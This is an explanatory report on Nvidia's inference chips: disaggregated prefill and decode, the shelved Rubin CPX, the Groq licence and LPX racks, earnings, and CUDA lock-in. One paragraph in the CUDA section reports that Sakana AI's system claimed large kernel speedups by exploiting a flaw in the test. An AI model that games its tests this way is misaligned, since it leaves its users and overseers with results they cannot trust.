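In the same 2023 talk, Dally said a single Nvidia chip had become about 1,000 times faster at inference in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. So most of the improvement came from specialising, and Nvidia can't repeat much of it. Patel and colleagues expect little further gain from shortening numbers below 4 bits, and note that sparsity has fallen well short of the promised doubling in practice. Nvidia could still specialise by using different chips for prefill and decode.

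### Disaggregated serving

When one GPU handles both stages, they get in each other's way. If a new user submits a long document, the GPU can either process it at once, which interrupts everybody else's answers, or finish those answers first and keep the new user waiting. Disaggregated serving avoids this by giving each stage its own pool of chips:

1. A router sends the request to a chip in the prefill pool, preferably one that already holds a KV cache for the opening of the same prompt.
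2. That chip processes the prompt, producing the KV cache and the first token of the answer.
3. The network copies the cache into the memory of a chip in the decode pool. This can begin with the first layers while the prefill chip is still working on later ones.
4. The decode chip adds the user to its batch and generates the rest of the answer.

Copying the cache takes much less time than prefill. Llama 3 70B's 43-gigabyte cache for a 128,000-token prompt would cross a 400-gigabit-per-second network link in just under a second. Prefill for the same prompt would take a B200 almost nine seconds, even at its peak 8-bit speed.

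Two research groups established the method. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a model of 13 billion weights on Nvidia's A100. One GPU doing both prefill and decode could answer 1.6 requests a second within set time limits. A GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6, and one doing only decode could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decode GPU could therefore serve 10 requests a second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice the rate of a GPU doing both. In the paper's full tests, DistServe served up to 7.4 times as many requests as the best software of the time.

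*Splitwise* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) also considered using different chips for the two stages. The H100 has just over three times the arithmetic speed of the A100 but only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth, so an operator could use new GPUs for prefill and keep old ones for decode. Patel and colleagues calculated from records of real requests to Microsoft's services that a split cluster could deliver 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost, or 2.35 times for the same cost and power.

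Nvidia released its own software for this, Dynamo, in March 2025. It routes requests, moves the caches and resizes the two pools. Anyone can use and change the code, and by March 2026 about a third of the roughly 100 contributions a day came from outside Nvidia, according to Buck.

Estimates of Dynamo's gains vary widely. When Nvidia released Dynamo, it advertised twice the output for Llama models on its Hopper GPUs and more than 30 times for DeepSeek-R1 on Blackwell racks. Buck later told EE Times that disaggregation produces two to four times as many tokens with models like Llama on Blackwell. In the MLPerf tests of September 2025, Nvidia's disaggregated system produced nearly 50% more output per GPU with Llama 3.1 405B than a conventional server with Blackwell GPUs. The MLPerf figure is the most trustworthy because the test had fixed rules, though part of the gain came from the faster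 links in Nvidia's large racks. Patel and colleagues found that disaggregation works very well only for some combinations of prompt and answer length and is otherwise disappointing.

Nvidia's newest racks add faster hardware to this software. According to Nvidia's figures in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026), the Vera Rubin NVL72 produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the Grace Blackwell rack, at about a tenth of the cost per token.

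### A GPU for prefill

Disaggregation on identical chips still wastes money, because a prefill GPU barely uses its expensive HBM. Rubin CPX was Nvidia's answer to that. Buck announced it for the end of 2026. Nvidia gave its speed as 30 petaflops in NVFP4, or 30,000 trillion operations a second. This figure counts the benefit of sparsity, and the chip's ordinary peak was 20 petaflops. The comparison with the standard Rubin GPU uses SemiAnalysis's figures:

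| | Rubin CPX | Standard Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in 4-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | 20 petaflops | 33.3 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB of GDDR7 | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory speed | 2 TB/s | 20.5 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs | about 1 terabit/s | 14.4 terabits/s |

Rubin CPX used GDDR7, the memory in gaming cards. It had 60% of the standard chip's arithmetic speed but a tenth of its memory bandwidth, so its ridge point was 10,000 operations per byte instead of about 1,600. With 4-bit weights, a chip does four operations per prompt token for each byte of weights it reads. Processing about 2,500 tokens together would therefore have kept CPX's arithmetic units busy, if the model used all its weights for each token. When decoding for a single user, the chip would have used 0.04% of its peak arithmetic speed.

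Nvidia also tripled the speed of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all earlier ones. Doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples this work. With Llama 3 70B and a prompt of 128,000 tokens, attention takes more arithmetic than the rest of the model. Nvidia therefore aimed the chip at video generation and at programming assistants that read a whole codebase.

According to Patel and colleagues, CPX's memory would have cost a fifth as much as the standard chip's, because GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM and CPX had less of it. CPX also didn't need CoWoS, the advanced packaging that connects a processor to HBM. The team estimated that an operator who used a standard Rubin GPU for prefill would waste $0.90 per GPU per hour on unused memory bandwidth, or almost $8,000 a year.

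Leaving out NVLink would have saved about another $8,000 per GPU. Prefill chips can do without it because they can work as a pipeline, in which each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. For DeepSeek-V3, each link has to carry only about 7 kilobytes per token. By SemiAnalysis's figures, eight CPX chips could have processed at most about 2.1 million tokens a second, while the slower link used in place of NVLink could have carried 18.3 million. The drawback is that a pipeline takes longer to produce the first token.

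Nvidia planned to put 144 CPX chips into a rack with 72 standard Rubin packages. This would have raised the rack's arithmetic speed from 3.6 to 8 exaflops with sparsity, and its memory bandwidth by about a fifth. The rack's power draw would have risen from about 190 to 370 kilowatts. The design also fixed the ratio of prefill to decode chips, although the best ratio depends on the model and the lengths of prompts and answers. Nvidia offered a separate CPX rack to customers who wanted to set the ratio themselves.

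### Five billion dollars from a hundred million?

Nvidia said that a $100 million investment in the new system could bring in as much as $5 billion in revenue, a return of 30 to 50 times. Buck told EE Times that the return depended on context length, among other factors, and would be highest for extremely long prompts.

The claim concerns revenue, so the buyer would still have to pay for electricity, staff and model development. Nvidia's announcement doesn't give a price per token or the period over which the revenue would be earned. At $10 per million tokens, earning $5 billion would mean selling 500 trillion tokens, or about 4 million every second for four years. The buyer would have to keep the machines busy throughout, and the price would have to hold even though Nvidia would be selling the same machines to the buyer's competitors.

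The ratio is implausible for the whole market. If all of Nvidia's data-centre customers earned 50 times what they spent in its October quarter, those purchases would bring in about $5.4 trillion. At most, the ratio applies to a few early buyers who charge high prices to process very long prompts.

### What rivals were supposed to do

Patel and colleagues compared CPX in importance with Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack. They predicted that all of Nvidia's competitors would have to rethink their plans and develop prefill chips. Google, Amazon and Meta could at least use such chips for their own services, but AMD lacked comparable internal demand to fund another chip. SemiAnalysis expected AMD not to catch up until 2027.

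Their reasoning about costs was sound, but the forecast assumed that Nvidia would ship the chip. A rival that redesigned its products in September 2025 would have copied a chip that Nvidia withdrew the following March. AMD's joint system with Cerebras uses existing AMD GPUs for prefill. The SemiAnalysis article was more prescient in suggesting that Nvidia also make a chip for decode.

### Why Nvidia withdrew it

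Jensen Huang did not mention Rubin CPX in his March 2026 keynote at GTC, Nvidia's main conference. It was also missing from his slides, which showed new chips based on Groq's technology (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026).

"We've pulled CPX," Buck told reporters at the conference, but he said it was "still a good idea". Nvidia wanted to concentrate that year on speeding up decode with the Groq-based LPU, and it could only bring out so many chips at once. Buck also gave technical reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's transcript. Faster prefill only shortens the wait for the first token, whereas faster decode speeds up every token after it. Prefill is also easy to spread over more chips, so an operator who finds it too slow can add standard Rubin GPUs or use older ones.

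Buck's account is plausible. CPX would have made prefill cheaper, but customers' existing GPUs already handled it well enough. The LPU offered speeds that Nvidia's GPUs could not reach and that Groq and Cerebras were already selling. With room for only one more chip in 2026, Nvidia had good reason to choose the LPU.

In *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, Zuhair suggests instead that customers' priorities had shifted from long contexts to the wait for the first token. This explanation is puzzling, since CPX was designed to shorten that wait. The year's rise in memory prices may have contributed, since the original case for CPX depended on cheap GDDR7, but Buck did not mention it.

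He also did not mention cannibalisation, though CPX could have taken sales from a more expensive Nvidia GPU. Fear of losing those sales is an unlikely motive for shelving the chip, because Nvidia knew about the overlap when it announced CPX and had presented the saving as the main reason to buy it.

### Delayed or cancelled?

Much of the trade press called Rubin CPX cancelled, while other reports called it delayed. In the session with reporters, Buck said Nvidia had "pulled" the chip and would think about it more for the next generation, but he didn't call it cancelled or delayed. Zuhair, citing the German site ComputerBase, takes this to mean that a similar chip will come in the Feynman generation, due in 2028.

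It may come back sooner. By early September 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo was reporting that Nvidia had restarted the project and planned to begin production in the first quarter of 2027, according to 李, in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, also has the chip arriving in early 2027. Kuo describes a very different product from the one Nvidia announced:

- It has 168 gigabytes of HBM4 in place of GDDR7.
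- Its arithmetic speed is close to that of a standard Rubin GPU, and it draws the same 2,300 watts. SemiAnalysis had estimated about 800 watts for the original.
- Eight chips in a tray communicate over NVLink, at less than half the standard speed.
- It has its own racks, which customers can buy in blocks of 64 chips, so Nvidia no longer fixes the ratio of prefill to decode.

In November HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed at a supercomputing conference that CPX was cancelled. That would contradict Kuo's report, unless it refers only to the original design. ServerNews' *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (2026), a longer report on the same announcement, says only that Nvidia had changed its plans for CPX. The HardverFokusz article is short and is weak evidence for a new decision, but Kuo's report is an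 analyst's account of a plan and could also be wrong or out of date. Nvidia appears to have cancelled the GDDR7 chip it announced in 2025, but whether a successor will ship in 2027 is uncertain.

### Why specialising is risky even for Nvidia

Like a startup's chip, Rubin CPX had to beat Nvidia's standard GPU, since the standard Rubin could do the same job and was coming out anyway. Operators can also move a standard GPU from prefill to decode when demand changes, but CPX would have been almost useless for decode, so buyers had to predict how much prefill their customers would need for several years. Kuo estimates that prefill makes up more than half of all inference work, which suggests a large market, but the share varies between services.

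If Kuo is right, Nvidia responded to these problems by making the chip less specialised. The new version has much more memory bandwidth and faster links, so its cost must be closer to the standard GPU's. It is probably useful for more kinds of work, but the saving that justified a separate chip has shrunk.

Nvidia could shelve CPX without much harm because it still had other GPUs to sell. It had named the programming tool Cursor and the video company Runway among CPX's first users, and Tom's Hardware thought that some customers might already have adapted their software to the chip. But that software could still run on other Rubin GPUs, whereas Intel's customers had to start again when Intel dropped Nervana. A startup with only one chip, such as Etched, would have had nothing to sell if it had withdrawn that chip after six months.

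Nvidia is still developing specialised GPUs. In November 2026 it announced Rubin HPC, a scientific simulation chip with more than 50,000 ordinary cores, which Nvidia says will be three times as fast as Blackwell (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*). The chip is due in 2028, but ServerNews warns that Nvidia could change its plans, as it did with CPX.

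## Why did Nvidia pay for Groq's technology, and what did it build with it?

The decode chip that displaced Rubin CPX came from Groq, a company founded in 2016. Groq had designed the LPU and ran its own cloud service, GroqCloud, on it. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and was hiring its founder, Jonathan Ross. Less than three months later, Nvidia presented a rack of 256 LPUs that works beside its newest GPUs.

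### The terms of the deal

Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) reproduces Groq's statement in full. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology, so Groq can still license it to others. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other employees would move to Nvidia. Groq would stay independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and continue to run GroqCloud. The statement gave no price. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reports that the companies also confirmed Nvidia would build Groq's design into future products.

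The widely quoted price of $20 billion comes from Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had invested in Groq. He was the main source for CNBC's report that Nvidia was buying the whole company. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*, so Davis's figure was almost three times the latest valuation.

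Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* later gave a lower total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia still owed nearly all of that $4 billion at the end of April 2026. The $3 billion difference from the earlier figure may be pay for Groq's former staff, which accounting rules usually treat as wages rather than part of a purchase price, but that is a guess.

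Nvidia valued Groq's technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded the other $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to a particular asset. Nvidia attributed this goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology. It did not buy any Groq shares, existing products or customer contracts.

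### Why Nvidia was willing to pay $17 billion

Nvidia could easily afford the $17 billion, which was about seven weeks of its profit in fiscal 2026, and in return it got a chip that was almost ready to sell. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, published by SemiAnalysis, that the Groq 3 LPU contains no Nvidia design work. Nvidia could hardly have designed its own equivalent before about 2028, given how long new chips take.

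Groq made its first LPU in 2020 using an old 14-nanometre process. It never sold the second because the links between chips could not reach their advertised speed. Groq appears to have fixed this in the third, which Nvidia now sells.

The LPU's supply chain was probably another attraction. Samsung makes the LPU, which has no HBM and needs no advanced packaging. Nvidia's GPUs depend on TSMC's newest processes and on HBM, both of which were scarce in 2026. Patel and colleagues therefore describe the LPU as "true incremental revenue", because Nvidia can make more LPUs without making fewer GPUs.

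The deal also removed a possible supplier to Nvidia's customers. OpenAI had been in talks to use Groq's chips for some of its inference, and the talks ended after the deal was announced, according to a Reuters report that two US senators cited in a letter to Nvidia. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. These events are one reason the deal attracted regulators' attention, though they do not prove that Nvidia wanted to keep Groq away from OpenAI.

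### Did Nvidia avoid a merger review?

In the United States, companies must report large mergers to the government, which can try to block them. They normally don't have to report a non-exclusive licence followed by some hiring. Large technology companies have used this structure repeatedly. In 2024, Microsoft paid the AI startup Inflection about $650 million to use its models and hire most of its staff. Nvidia made a similar deal worth more than $900 million with Enfabrica, a maker of networking chips, three months before the Groq deal. Patel and colleagues think regulators would probably have stopped Nvidia from buying Groq outright. The licence also took effect immediately, while a merger might have taken many months.

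Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal (2026) argued against the deal in a March letter to Jensen Huang. They wrote that other companies may still license Groq's technology, but that the licence is worth much less now that the people who would improve the technology work for Nvidia. They cited a federal rule under which regulators look at the substance of a deal and disregard any device that companies use to avoid reporting a merger. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, had made the same point more bluntly in December, writing that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

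Nvidia recorded goodwill from the deal, which gives the senators some support. A company records goodwill when it acquires a business, but not normally when it licenses patents. However, the accounting test differs from the legal one, so the goodwill does not show that Nvidia broke the law.

Nvidia can reply that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that its engineers are free to work elsewhere. A spokesperson called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that antitrust cases usually depend on one company gaining control of another, and that the non-exclusive licence gave Nvidia no such control. She adds that all of Nvidia's points can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did.

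Nvidia's deal with Groq may have reduced competition, even though Groq had not released a new chip in five years and arguably posed little threat. Groq's third chip worked, Nvidia contributed nothing to its design, and Groq might have sold it independently in 2026, perhaps to OpenAI.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that his agency was examining whether companies structured such deals to escape review, according to 许 (2026), in *规避反垄断审查？英伟达被美司法部调查*. In September the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department had opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after it was announced, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information but had reached no conclusion. It could seek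 a fine, which by itself would leave the engineers and the licence with Nvidia, but observers thought it unlikely to try to undo the deal.

Groq remains an independent cloud company, but it has become an Nvidia customer. It raised $350 million in a funding round that Nvidia joined, and in August 2026 it became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. Groq says more than six million developers have used its service, GroqCloud. It plans to buy racks of the LPU, a chip it designed itself, from Nvidia and install them for GroqCloud with help from the computer maker Dell.

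### The Groq 3 LPX rack

Nvidia calls the rack Groq 3 LPX. It has 16 trays of 16 LPUs, and each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM. The table compares the rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72, the GPU rack that stands beside it. The LPU's arithmetic speed comes from Patel and colleagues, and the total SRAM speed is one LPU's 150 terabytes a second multiplied by 256. The other figures come from Nvidia.

| | Groq 3 LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
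|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs |
| Fast memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20,700 GB of HBM4 |
| Speed of that memory | 38 petabytes/s | 1.6 petabytes/s |
| Peak arithmetic | 0.3 exaflops (8-bit) | 3.6 exaflops (4-bit) |

The LPX rack reads its memory 24 times as fast but has less than a hundredth of the capacity.

The LPUs split each layer of a model among themselves, so they constantly exchange small pieces of data. Sending these takes little time, but on an ordinary network the chips also have to agree on a route, check that the receiver is ready and wait for other traffic. With only a few users, these fixed delays can take longer than the work itself. The LPX rack avoids most of them as follows:

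1. The compiler divides the model's weights among the LPUs and fixes the timetable in advance, exact to the tick of the clock.
2. Each LPU calculates its share of a layer. As soon as it has 320 bytes of results, it sends them on, while it works on the next 320.
3. The receiving LPU uses the data on the tick when it arrives, with no request or confirmation.
4. Every LPU has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart slightly. The hardware and software correct the drift at intervals so that the timetable stays valid.

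According to Patel and colleagues, each LPU links directly to the 15 others in its tray and to one LPU in each of the other 15 trays, so data can reach any chip in the rack in at most two steps. Each tray also contains an Intel CPU and two of the programmable chips that connect the LPUs to the GPUs over Ethernet.

Developers cannot yet program the LPUs directly in CUDA, according to daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*. For now they depend on Nvidia to support a model through the compiler.

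### How GPUs and LPUs share each layer

A model of 31 billion weights fits in one LPX rack, so the LPUs can do all of the decode after the GPUs process the prompt and hand over the KV cache once. With a model of a trillion weights and a long context, the caches would take up too much SRAM, so Nvidia splits the work inside each layer.

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention reads the KV cache, which is different for every user and grows with each token. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using weights shared by all users. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are feed-forward networks.

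Attention needs a large memory, which the GPUs have. The feed-forward weights never change, so the compiler can plan their use in advance and keep them in SRAM. For each new token, the racks work like this:

1. The Rubin GPUs run attention for the first layer, reading the user's KV cache from their HBM.
2. They send the result over the network to the LPUs that hold the feed-forward weights, or the selected experts, for that layer.
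3. The LPUs run the feed-forward network and send their result back.
4. The GPUs start attention for the second layer, and the racks repeat the exchange until the last layer produces a token.

Very little data crosses between the racks. With Llama 3 70B, sending a 16-kilobyte result there and back for each of the 80 layers adds up to 2.6 megabytes per token. The much larger KV cache stays where it is.

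Delay is a bigger problem than data volume, because every token makes 80 round trips between the GPUs and LPUs, one for each layer. At 400 tokens a second, each layer has about 31 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward step and both transfers. Patel and colleagues warn that these transfers can become the bottleneck when users want very fast answers. The usual remedy is to split users into groups, so that the LPUs work on one group while the GPUs work on another. This keeps both kinds of chip busy, but it does not shorten the transfer time for any one user.

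The split also frees HBM on the GPUs, which no longer store the feed-forward weights that make up most of a large model. The GPUs can use that memory for caches and serve more users at once. Each expert then receives more tokens at a time, which makes better use of the hardware.

### Drafting tokens for a GPU to check

The LPUs can also help without taking over any part of the large model. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. The LPUs run the draft model and the GPUs run the large one:

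1. The draft model writes, say, four tokens very quickly.
2. The large model processes all four in a single pass, much as it would process a very short prompt.
3. It keeps the guesses it agrees with, up to the first mistake, and replaces the wrong token with its own.
4. The draft model continues from there.

Checking four tokens takes barely longer than producing one, because the GPU reads the weights only once for all four. The large model still determines the content of the answer. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, a gain of 2 gives the user nearly 200 tokens a second instead of 100.

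Only the draft tokens cross the network, so the racks don't have to exchange data in every layer. A draft model takes up tens of gigabytes, which fits in one LPX rack. But GPUs can already draft tokens themselves, so the LPUs save only drafting time. Drafting is therefore the cheaper way to add LPUs to a very large model, but it probably adds less speed.

### What the speed test measured

Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens a second for one user on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative. In Nvidia's own test on coding problems, the median was 4,767 tokens a second.

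Artificial Analysis measured 3,382 tokens a second with a context of 10,000 tokens, so the longer context did not slow the system down. A rough calculation suggests that reading memory takes so little of the time that a longer cache hardly matters. Gemma's weights take up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If Nvidia spread every layer evenly over a full rack, the LPUs could read all the weights in less than 2 microseconds, but each token took about 290. Most of the time must then go on passing results between chips and waiting for them, despite the careful timetable.

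The test is good evidence that LPX is extremely fast for one user of a fairly small model, but it provides little evidence about cost. Nvidia owned the system and kept it in one of its own data centres, whereas Artificial Analysis's comparisons are mostly with commercial services, which have to share their chips among many customers. Speed per user also doesn't show how many users the rack can serve at that speed, how much power it draws or what a token costs. SemiAnalysis has long argued that LPUs on their own are too expensive for serving tokens in large numbers, and the test does not contradict this.

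### Thirty-five times more than what?

When Nvidia (2026) unveiled LPX in March, it advertised that LPX combined with Vera Rubin would deliver up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt than the GB200 NVL72, a rack from the earlier Blackwell generation. The figure is for models with a trillion weights and assumes that each user receives 400 tokens a second and has a context of 400,000 tokens. Nvidia's product page describes this as projected performance, subject to change.

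These conditions favour LPX, because a Blackwell rack can serve very few users at 400 tokens a second. At ordinary speeds the gain would be much smaller, and GPUs alone might well be cheaper.

The headline figure also includes the gain from the new GPUs, without separating it from the gain from LPX. If the tenfold gain that Nvidia advertises for Vera Rubin alone held at 400 tokens a second, LPX would multiply the result by only 3.5. LPX would contribute more if the GPU gain were smaller at that speed, which it may be, since GPUs lose efficiency at high speeds.

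Throughput per megawatt doesn't include the price of the racks, and a large model needs many of them. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill about eight LPX racks, or 2,000 LPUs, and the operator must buy GPUs as well. Nvidia's chart for a two-trillion-weight model, which would fill about 16 racks, is also a projection, based on a hypothetical enlarged version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The independent test covers a model that fits in one rack, while the figures for the largest models are Nvidia's forecasts. Neither gives a cost per token on a frontier model.

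Nvidia also promises up to 10 times more revenue, which depends on what customers will pay for speed. Prices go as high as $45 per million tokens, according to the summary on daily.dev. At that price, a user who received 400 tokens a second continuously would pay about $65 an hour. A software company might accept this for an agent that saves its programmers' time, but most chatbot users would not.

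### From announcement to customers

Nvidia unveiled LPX on 16 March 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year. On 24 August it announced that the rack was in full production. It named the Amsterdam-based company Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt it, for Token Factory, a service that runs models for developers. Groq said it would also be among the first adopters.

Neither announcement gave a number of racks, and Nebius's deployment was still a plan when Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* described the launch. SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, two better-known companies in Nvidia's August announcement, were adopting Nvidia's CPUs and networking equipment respectively, not LPX. Nvidia met its timetable for production, but there is little public evidence of paying customers using LPX. No large cloud company or leading AI laboratory was among the first named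 buyers. Amazon is building a similar combination from its own Trainium chips and Cerebras's wafers.

A large model needs several racks working together, and few companies can afford to experiment on that scale. Orders from one or two of Nvidia's biggest customers would be better evidence about the economics of LPX than another speed record.

### Does LPX take sales from Nvidia's GPUs?

For now, LPX almost certainly adds to Nvidia's sales. The largest models still need Rubin GPUs to process the prompt and compute attention, so a customer who wants LPX has to own GPUs as well. Nvidia also has more GPU orders than it can fill, so if one customer bought LPX racks in place of some GPUs, Nvidia could sell those GPUs to another customer.

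LPX could still displace GPUs in two ways. First, many data centres have a fixed supply of electricity, so every megawatt that goes to LPX is unavailable for GPUs. Second, LPUs can do all of decode for a model as small as Gemma 4 31B, so a company that serves only small models at high speed would need GPUs mainly to process prompts. Nvidia's accounts don't show how often either happens, because they divide data-centre revenue by type of customer, not by chip.

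Nvidia could recover the $17 billion even if LPX never becomes a large business. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, that would take $23 billion in LPX sales, excluding further development costs. This is about 5% of what Nvidia's data-centre business would sell in a year at its October 2026 rate.

The answer could change with the next chips. Patel and colleagues expect a minor update, the LP35, which Samsung will also make. It will support Nvidia's 4-bit format, so a trillion weights should fit in about half as many racks. The LP40, planned for the Feynman generation in 2028, is a bigger change. Nvidia will contribute more of the design and replace Groq's links with NVLink, so LPUs and GPUs can communicate more directly. It also plans to stack DRAM on the chip, which would ease the LPU's shortage of memory but make it slightly slower.

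But the LP40 will need an advanced TSMC process and TSMC's advanced packaging. If those are still scarce in 2028, each LP40 will use capacity that Nvidia could have used for a GPU.

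## What protects Nvidia when a rival has a better chip?

For more than a year before Nvidia licensed Groq's design, Groq and Cerebras could generate text for a single user faster than any Nvidia GPU. Nvidia's sales kept rising steeply anyway, so most buyers must have wanted something besides the speed of one chip. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, attributes Nvidia's strength to the software, systems and supply chain it has built around its chips. Nvidia also releases new products every year and has plenty of room to cut prices.

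### Nvidia's results of 17 November 2026

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its operating expenses, mainly research and overheads, were $9.2 billion, which is more than AMD's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

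Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter and a lower gross margin of 71% to 72%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). The margin is expected to fall mainly because component costs are rising. Küfner's *Nvidia: Deshalb sinken die Margen* (2026) points to shortages of memory chips and manufacturing capacity.

Nvidia had been warning about these costs for a year. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said Nvidia was "working to hold gross margins in the mid-seventies", according to climateerinvest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Moriarty (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* that in August 2026 Huang lowered the target for the following fiscal year to 72–73%. Huang resigned in November, and Kress is now also interim chief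 executive. She described the coming quarter as the low point for margins, according to the transcript in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

A price war would also lower Nvidia's margin, but these figures show little sign of one. At a 71.5% margin, Nvidia's gross profit would be about $93 billion in the next quarter, up from $87 billion in the last, although the next quarter has an extra week.

### Why estimates of market share differ

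Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market run from about 74% to 90%. Much of the difference depends on how analysts treat the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Most of these chips are never sold, so they have no market price.

Suppose that in one year Nvidia sells $90 billion of AI chips, and AMD and other suppliers sell $10 billion. Cloud companies also spend $12 billion on making their own chips, and would have paid $22 billion for equivalent chips from a supplier. These figures are invented, but they produce the whole range of estimates:

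| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips that suppliers sell to others | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Custom cloud chips as well, at cost | 90 ÷ 112 | 80% |
| Custom cloud chips as well, at market value | 90 ÷ 122 | 74% |

Nvidia's share would usually be smaller if measured in chips instead of dollars, because its chips are expensive. Including all its data-centre revenue would make the share larger, because that revenue also covers networking equipment and CPUs.

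Nvidia's share of inference, where most startups compete, is harder to estimate. Chen (2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*. Nvidia's accounts cannot confirm this because the company does not report the two separately, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

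### Is CUDA still hard to leave?

Most people who build AI models no longer write CUDA code themselves. They use PyTorch, which takes an instruction such as "multiply these two tables" and passes it to a routine for whatever chip is in the machine. The same program can therefore run on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Its speed depends on those routines, called kernels. Programmers tend to write the best new kernels for Nvidia first, because most of them have Nvidia hardware. Anyone who buys a different chip has to wait for an equivalent or pay engineers to write one.

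Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021, makes kernels easier to move between chips. The programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and a compiler works out how to divide the job among a particular chip's threads and memory. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues at IBM describe an attention kernel written entirely in Triton for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Their first version reached 19.7% of the speed of the best existing kernel. Much redesign and automatic tuning raised that to 105.9%. Portable code can therefore be as fast as code written for one company's chips, but in 2025 getting that speed still took specialists.

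AI is now taking over some of that specialist work. For *KernelBench* (2025), Ouyang, Guo and colleagues asked language models to write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch tasks. The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of them. *CUDA Agent* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, described a model that beat PyTorch's compiler on at least 90% of the tasks at every difficulty level.

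Both studies used Nvidia GPUs, so they show that AI can write fast kernels but not that it can free a company from CUDA. *GEAK* (2025), a study by AMD, is more relevant because its AI agent wrote Triton kernels for AMD's chips. Up to 63% of them were correct, and they ran up to 2.59 times as fast as the reference versions. Models have improved a lot since then, so the Anthropic engineer's work moving a model to AMD's racks in a weekend may better show what is possible now.

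AI-written kernels still need careful testing. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its AI system had made some CUDA kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and Sakana acknowledged it. Nvidia can also use AI to improve its own kernels, so cheaper programming may not close the gap in speed. But it lowers the cost of leaving Nvidia, which matters more to a buyer whose alternative chip is already good enough.

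CUDA protects Nvidia least with its largest customers. If moving to another chip costs $20 million in engineers' time, that adds 20% to a $100 million order but only 0.2% to a $10 billion order. Kress expects the leading AI laboratories to account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue this year. They and the big cloud companies can afford to support several kinds of chip. A hospital or a small software company would usually find it simpler to stay with Nvidia.

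US export rules are also pushing Chinese companies away from CUDA. Koh reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, and that the two companies will develop programming tools together. DeepSeek publishes its models, so tools that work well with those models could attract other developers, at first mostly in China.

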